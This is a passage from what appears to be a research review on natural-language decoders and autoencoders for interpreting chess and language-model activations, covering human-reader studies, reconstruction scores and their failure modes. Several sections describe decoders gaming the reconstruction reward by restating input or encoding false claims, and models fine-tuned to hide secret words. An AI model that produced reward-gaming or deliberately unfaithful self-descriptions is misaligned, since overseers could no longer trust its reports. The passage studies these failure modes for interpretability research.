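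In the third row of the table, o3 never saw Stockfish's strategy, yet its descriptions gave gpt-oss-120b nearly three-quarters of the improvement that descriptions of the real strategy did. The keywords account for some of that improvement, but when Cui and colleagues read the descriptions, they found that o3 had also added concrete moves from its own knowledge of chess. Subtracting the no-help score doesn't remove this contribution, because it comes from the model that wrote the description.

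#### LLAMIA's human readers

To test LLAMIA's commentary, Harini and colleagues asked 12 skilled players to read its commentary on positions and rate each position from −3, if Black was clearly winning, to +3, if White was. The researchers then calculated how closely each player's ratings correlated with Stockfish's evaluations.

In five simple positions, the average correlation was 0.82 with LLAMIA's commentary and 0.79 with commentary from the version that received the engine's output only as text. In five complex positions, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Without commentary, the players' correlation in the complex positions was only 0.15, so LLAMIA's commentary evidently helped them a lot. But five positions are a small sample, and a different five might have given quite different correlations.

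The study measures whether commentary leads people to a correct view of the position. LLAMIA reads BT4, but the study treats Stockfish's evaluation as the correct one. A decoder that used BT4 only to find the pieces and then judged the position well would get an excellent score. If BT4 misjudged a position and the decoder reported that judgment faithfully, the players' evaluations would end up further from Stockfish's and the score would fall.

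Replacing Stockfish's evaluations with BT4's own value output would make this a test of faithfulness to the agent, without new ratings from the players. Strong engines usually agree about who is winning, so the test would also need positions where they disagree. In Go, positions with the rings of stones that KataGo misjudges would be a good choice.

The players may also have copied verdicts from the commentary. One comment noted that the text-only version's commentary correctly stated that White was better without explaining why, so the researchers evidently left such verdicts in. That version received BT4's evaluations as text, so its low score may partly reflect what its commentary covered rather than what information it had.

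### Rebuilding the activations from a description

Natural language autoencoders replace the human or language-model reader with one trained to reproduce the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the version that Bazzani and Mossing and others have since tested. The reader, called the reconstructor, receives only the decoder's description of an activation $h$ and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared distance $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$.

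The researchers report the share of variation that the reconstructions capture,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This kind of training could discourage the decoder from answering from its own knowledge of the game, because it doesn't use answers from people or other engines as a key. If the decoder described the bishop-keeping agent as ready to trade its bishop, the reconstructor would produce activations closer to a normal agent's, and the decoder's reward would fall. The decoder also receives no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a question can suggest a plausible answer, as when someone asks whether a model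 thinks a user is Russian.

Deleting a true claim about the text from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, which is some evidence that the reward favours true statements. But the difference was too noisy to use as a check on individual claims, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

#### Invented descriptions

A description can score well on reconstruction even if its writer never had access to the activations. Another test in 2026 used autoencoders for three open-weight models solving competition mathematics problems. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 examples of real descriptions, then had it invent ten more for each model from the problem statement alone. The best of the ten allowed the activations to be reconstructed as accurately as the real description did, although a single invented description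 usually did worse.

Picking the best of ten descriptions uses the activations, because someone has to compare each reconstruction with them. Training similarly samples several descriptions and reinforces the ones that score highest. So a good reconstruction score doesn't prove that a description's account of the model's reasoning came from the activations.

The same test showed that reconstruction can miss small but important details. The researchers varied one number in a problem, the price of a can of soup, which changed how many cans a dollar would buy. For all three models, the average activation across these variants was a better estimate of the original activations than the autoencoder's reconstruction. Chess has many such details. Moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss while most of what the activations represent stays the same.

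#### Restating the input

A decoder could also earn a high reward by repeating what the model had read, which Bazzani and Mossing call a degenerate solution to the training objective. They found that longer training made descriptions worse on two of their tests while the reconstruction reward kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw descriptions that quoted parts of the input, but they argue that full copying is impossible because their descriptions are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the inputs are longer. This argument fails in chess, because a position's FEN and the last few moves would easily fit within that limit and include everything that BT4 receives. If the reconstructor contained a copy of BT4's first 14 layers, it could compute the activations at layer 14 exactly, and a description that only restated the input would get a perfect reward.

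Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give a better reply in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned copies of four language models to each hide one of three secret words, then gave the copies prompts that contained none of these words. At positions where the text was identical for all three copies of a model, the descriptions included the word hidden by the copy being described 12% to 25% of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Restating the text can't explain this difference, because the text was the same. The decoders had not been trained on these copies.

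The equivalent in chess would be to describe several fine-tuned copies of one agent on the same board. Training could apply the same idea by giving the reconstructor the board and rewarding the decoder only for improving on what the reconstructor could do with the board alone. Several agents would still be necessary, because with only one, a powerful reconstructor might succeed from the board alone.

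#### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be false even when the activation is accurately reconstructed from it. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. If a decoder always wrote "Black's king is in danger" when White's king was in danger, the reconstructor could learn to reverse it and reconstruct the activation as well as it would from a true statement.

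Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have two partial answers. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the decoders don't seem to rely on a code hidden in the exact wording. This wouldn't rule out an error like the reversed kings, since a translation would keep the mistake. They also edited descriptions to see how the model's output changed. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished poem and added the resulting change to Claude Opus 4.6's activations, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits reveal a causal connection but argue that these experiments leave open what the activation represents.

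In chess, a researcher could change "h7 is undefended" to "h7 is defended", add the resulting difference in the decoder's output to the agent's activations, and check whether the agent stops favouring a capture on h7. If the decoder had learned to swap the meanings of "defended" and "undefended", the edit would push the agent towards the capture instead.

#### Applying the method to a game network

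None of these studies applied the method to a chess or Go network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked only with language models. Torrielli and colleagues found trained autoencoders for four open-weight models, all of which are language models.

One obstacle to a chess version is that the decoder and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model they describe, and a copy of BT4 can't read or write English. A chess version would need one bridge from BT4's activations to a language model and another from the language model's text back to activations.

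The other obstacle is starting the training. Without preparation, the decoder wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude wrote these by reading the input text and imagining what a language model might be thinking about, without seeing any activations. This stage alone brought the reconstruction score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In chess, the natural substitute for the summaries would be a language model's analysis of the position, which would teach the decoder to answer from its own knowledge of the game before the reconstruction reward had any effect.
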